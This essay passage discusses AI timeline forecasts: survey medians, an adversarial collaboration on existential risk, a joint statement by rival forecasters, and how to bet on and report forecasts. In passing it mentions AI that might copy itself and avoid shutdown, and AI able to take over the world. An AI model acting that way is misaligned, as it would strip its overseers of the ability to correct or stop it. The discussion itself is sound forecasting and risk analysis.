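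The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this will happen if it does.

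| Forecaster | What has to happen | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027 | 2030 | 90% by some time after 2050 |
| Alexander | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 | 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world if its aims were bad, and doubles the rate of progress | 10% within 3 years | 2038 | 90% within 100 years |
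| Panel's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, supposing this happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039 | 2050 | 75% by 2065 |

The panel's superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Both groups' medians depend on a condition that each group gave an 80% chance of being met. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, about seven years later than a newspaper implies when it reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050".

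Some of the gap between Alexander and the panel comes from how their questions are worded. A system could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and still fail in a few occupations, cost too much, or leave most of the panel unconvinced. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of such jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but nobody can tell how much it does explain until the same people answer both questions.

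The panel also made forecasts that people can check sooner. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress was evidently faster than these forecasters expected. This is some reason to bring their longer-term forecasts forward, though a weaker one if they expect AGI to be late because of the hardest occupations rather than software.

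### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's 2023 attempt to find out why people disagree about AI risk. The project brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. The worried participants were all experts on the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and talking to the other side, and the median worried participant spent 31.

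At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

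The participants also looked for cruxes, which are claims that would change a person's mind about the matter in dispute if they changed their mind about the claim. They wanted questions that would be answered by 2030 and would move people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would impress them, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

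In one example of a question that counted as informative, a worried participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower the 25% estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. But the answer would most likely be no, and the participant's estimate would then rise by less than five points.

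Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they failed to agree. Both also expected powerful AI, giving a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

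A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain why talking may not be enough to end the disagreement. According to the summary in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, perfectly rational people can't disagree if they started with the same probabilities and their current beliefs and rationality are common knowledge among them. The worried group and the sceptics seem to have started with different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't require them to agree.

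Adversarial collaborations on other topics have had similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. The AI project had a similar benefit, since it showed that the two groups were close on some questions, including the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which they put at 40% and 30%.

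### A joint statement

In July 2025, some of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* writers attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by both teams and Nicholas Carlini, appeared in Asterisk that November. Carlini, who had brought them together, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

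They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median estimates for its arrival between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. But all five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then, and that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They also agreed that AI would soon match experts on most existing tests, yet might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They wanted AI companies to be more open and opposed putting AI in control of critical systems.

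The statement narrowed the dispute without settling it. If the two camps expect much the same events until the end of the decade, what happens before then will tell us little about which is right. Rosenberg and colleagues had found the same thing with different people and a different method.

Opponents can also be wrong about what they agree on. The five expected that in early 2029, AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But in 2026, AI models solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Anyone defending the forecast now has to explain what "independently" and "new science" exclude, and the statement doesn't define either term.

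### Stating the other side's view

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how easily such conversations go wrong. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that there was no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people who work in teams and use tools, including AI, so biological limits were irrelevant to their prediction. In the end, they could not work out where they and Alexander disagreed.

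Asking Alexander to restate their claim first would probably have exposed the problem immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor have had better results from moderated conversations, which they have tried eight to ten times in a year. Each side can correct the other right away, and people are more willing to ask stupid questions when they know someone will edit the recording. Restating a view doesn't persuade anyone by itself, as the institute's project showed, but it prevents people from spending weeks refuting something nobody believes.

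### Bets

People who bet on a disagreement have to agree on what would count as being wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and another gives it 20%. They could agree that the first wins £65 from the second if it happens and pays £35 if it doesn't. The first expects to gain 0.5 × 65 − 0.5 × 35, or £15, and the second expects to gain 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 65, which is also £15. If the milestone happens, an observer who had trusted them equally should give the first forecaster's view about 71% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2)), so one bet provides some evidence but can't settle the whole argument.

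Bets on extinction are harder to arrange because nobody can collect afterwards, so the optimist has to pay in advance. Suppose an optimist pays £100 now, and the pessimist repays £200 in twelve years if people are still here. Someone who doesn't expect extinction at all might take the pessimist's side of this apparently even-odds bet as a loan at about 6% a year.

Yudkowsky's bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030 has given his opponents a prediction to hold him to, though it hasn't persuaded them. In an online discussion of Cotra's forecast, he said he had told Cotra mainly that nobody knew the date and, when pressed, that Cotra's date was too late. A commenter answered that his bet and other remarks implied a median between 2028 and 2030. If AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, the commenter argued, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have done worse than Cotra's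 explicit one.

### Whether to trade timelines at all

Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of exchanging AI timelines and compares it to exchanging star signs. He thinks saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of things that are wrong. He also thought the title *AI 2027* would discredit people who worry about AI when 2027 came. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had asked for his advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Others said that people who believe little time is left should say so publicly, so that others can prepare and they can admit their mistake if they are wrong.

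The comparison with star signs has some support. Ord also complains that people pick a camp and gloat when the latest news favours it. In the institute's project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal important new evidence, but they can't rule out social pressure. A date that someone repeats without reasons may therefore reflect their friends' views more than the evidence about AI.

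But it is hard to criticize other people's dates while keeping quiet about your own. Yudkowsky accepts that if he calls a forecast invalid, others can fairly ask whether it is too early or too late. "I don't know when, but 2050 is too late for a median" is a consistent answer, but it is also a forecast, because it gives AI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2050. His objection is strongest against numbers given without explanation, and forecasters can largely meet it by saying what their numbers mean and where they came from.

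### Reporting a forecast

A useful forecast starts with a definition of the milestone. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to climb into it, but once inside, they can't say exactly when they entered. A loose definition may be enough when the milestone is decades away, but as AI gets closer, forecasters need to name something observable. They should also state any condition on the forecast, such as the panel's supposition that AGI will arrive before 2100.

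The forecast should then give a range, including the chance that the event happens very late or never. It helps to say how much of the range reflects ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star could then be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and reporting only a number in the middle would hide that someone could narrow the range by looking at the die.

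Forecasters should separate their own view from what they have taken from others. Suppose Nina's own reasoning gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035, but she gives equal weight to a panel that says 20%, and so reports 40%. Omar, who also knows about the panel, averages her 40% with its 20% and gets 30%, which counts the panel twice. If Nina had said "60% on my own reasoning, 40% after allowing for the panel", he could have averaged her 60% with the panel's 20% and reached 40% too.

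Finally, forecasters should name the premise that would most change their forecast, and say by how much. Alexander says one of the biggest gaps in his picture is how much AI will speed up its own development, and that nobody else knows either. A forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance by 2034 if AI has clearly accelerated research by the end of 2028, and 35% if it hasn't. If they also give that acceleration a 60% chance, their overall forecast is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 50%. Someone who disagrees can dispute any of the three figures, and at the end of 2028 both will know which of the two forecasts applies.
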